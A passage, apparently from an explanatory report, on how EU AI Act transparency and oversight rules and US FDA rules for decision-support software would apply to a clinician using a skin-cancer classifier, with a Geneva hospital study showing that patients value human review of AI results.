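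Patients may care more about a human checking the result than about an explanation. Bjelogrlic and colleagues held workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with staff, students and patient representatives. Human review of automated decisions was rated critical by 84% of participants, a higher share than for any other form of transparency. A short briefing on explanation methods made little difference to how much transparency they wanted. But only six of the 31 people first selected were included as patients, carers or parents, so this is weak evidence about patients in general.

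### What European law requires

Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, what circumstances could make it unsafe, and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or override its output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them.

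A skin classifier sold as a medical device will generally count as high-risk, but these requirements don't apply to it yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. The requirements were delayed partly because European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that developers need.

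Articles 13 and 14 might never apply directly to skin classifiers. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the rules for medical devices. It would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of regulated products, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. Under the 2024 Act, most requirements for high-risk AI, including these two articles, don't apply directly to products in Section B. The EU could still write similar requirements into its medical-device rules.

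If Article 13 does apply, it could help the clinician considerably. If the instructions gave the classifier's accuracy separately for light and dark skin, she could work out which diagnosis was more likely for her patient, as in the earlier example. But Article 13 doesn't specifically require developers to report how often the classifier is right when a doctor disagrees with it.

Article 14 would help her less. It ensures she can overrule the classifier but gives her no way to tell when she should. It could protect her somewhat in court, since a lawyer would find it harder to present overruling the software as misuse. A warning about over-reliance could also make her too sceptical of a classifier that is right.

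The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers decisions based on AI used for the high-risk purposes listed separately in Annex III, for which the rules apply from 2 December 2027. That list includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary diagnosis from a photograph. Where the right applies, the patient gets an explanation of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital could meet this requirement by saying that the program reported melanoma, the doctor disagreed, and they removed the mole to be safe. Neither the doctor nor the patient would learn why the program reported melanoma.

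### What American law requires

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. In its guidance on this exemption, finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends describing in plain language how the software works, what data its developers used and how they tested it.

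The clinician's classifier can't qualify, because another condition excludes software that analyses medical images. The requirement for independent review therefore doesn't apply to the kind of program whose reasons are hardest to review. Such programs must instead meet the FDA's device rules, which rely mainly on accuracy tests.

A language model that answers questions from written records might qualify for the exemption if it shows the passages its recommendations are based on. But a doctor who can review those passages may still miss a mistake, as the experiment with CORA showed.

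The FDA's 2026 order on skin-cancer devices requires manufacturers to compare doctors' accuracy with and without the device, which comes closer to giving the clinician a number she could use. If such a study recorded each doctor's unaided diagnosis, the device's output and the pathology result, it would also show whether the doctor or the device was right when they disagreed. If regulators required manufacturers to publish those figures, she could use them to weigh the device's diagnosis and to justify her decision afterwards.
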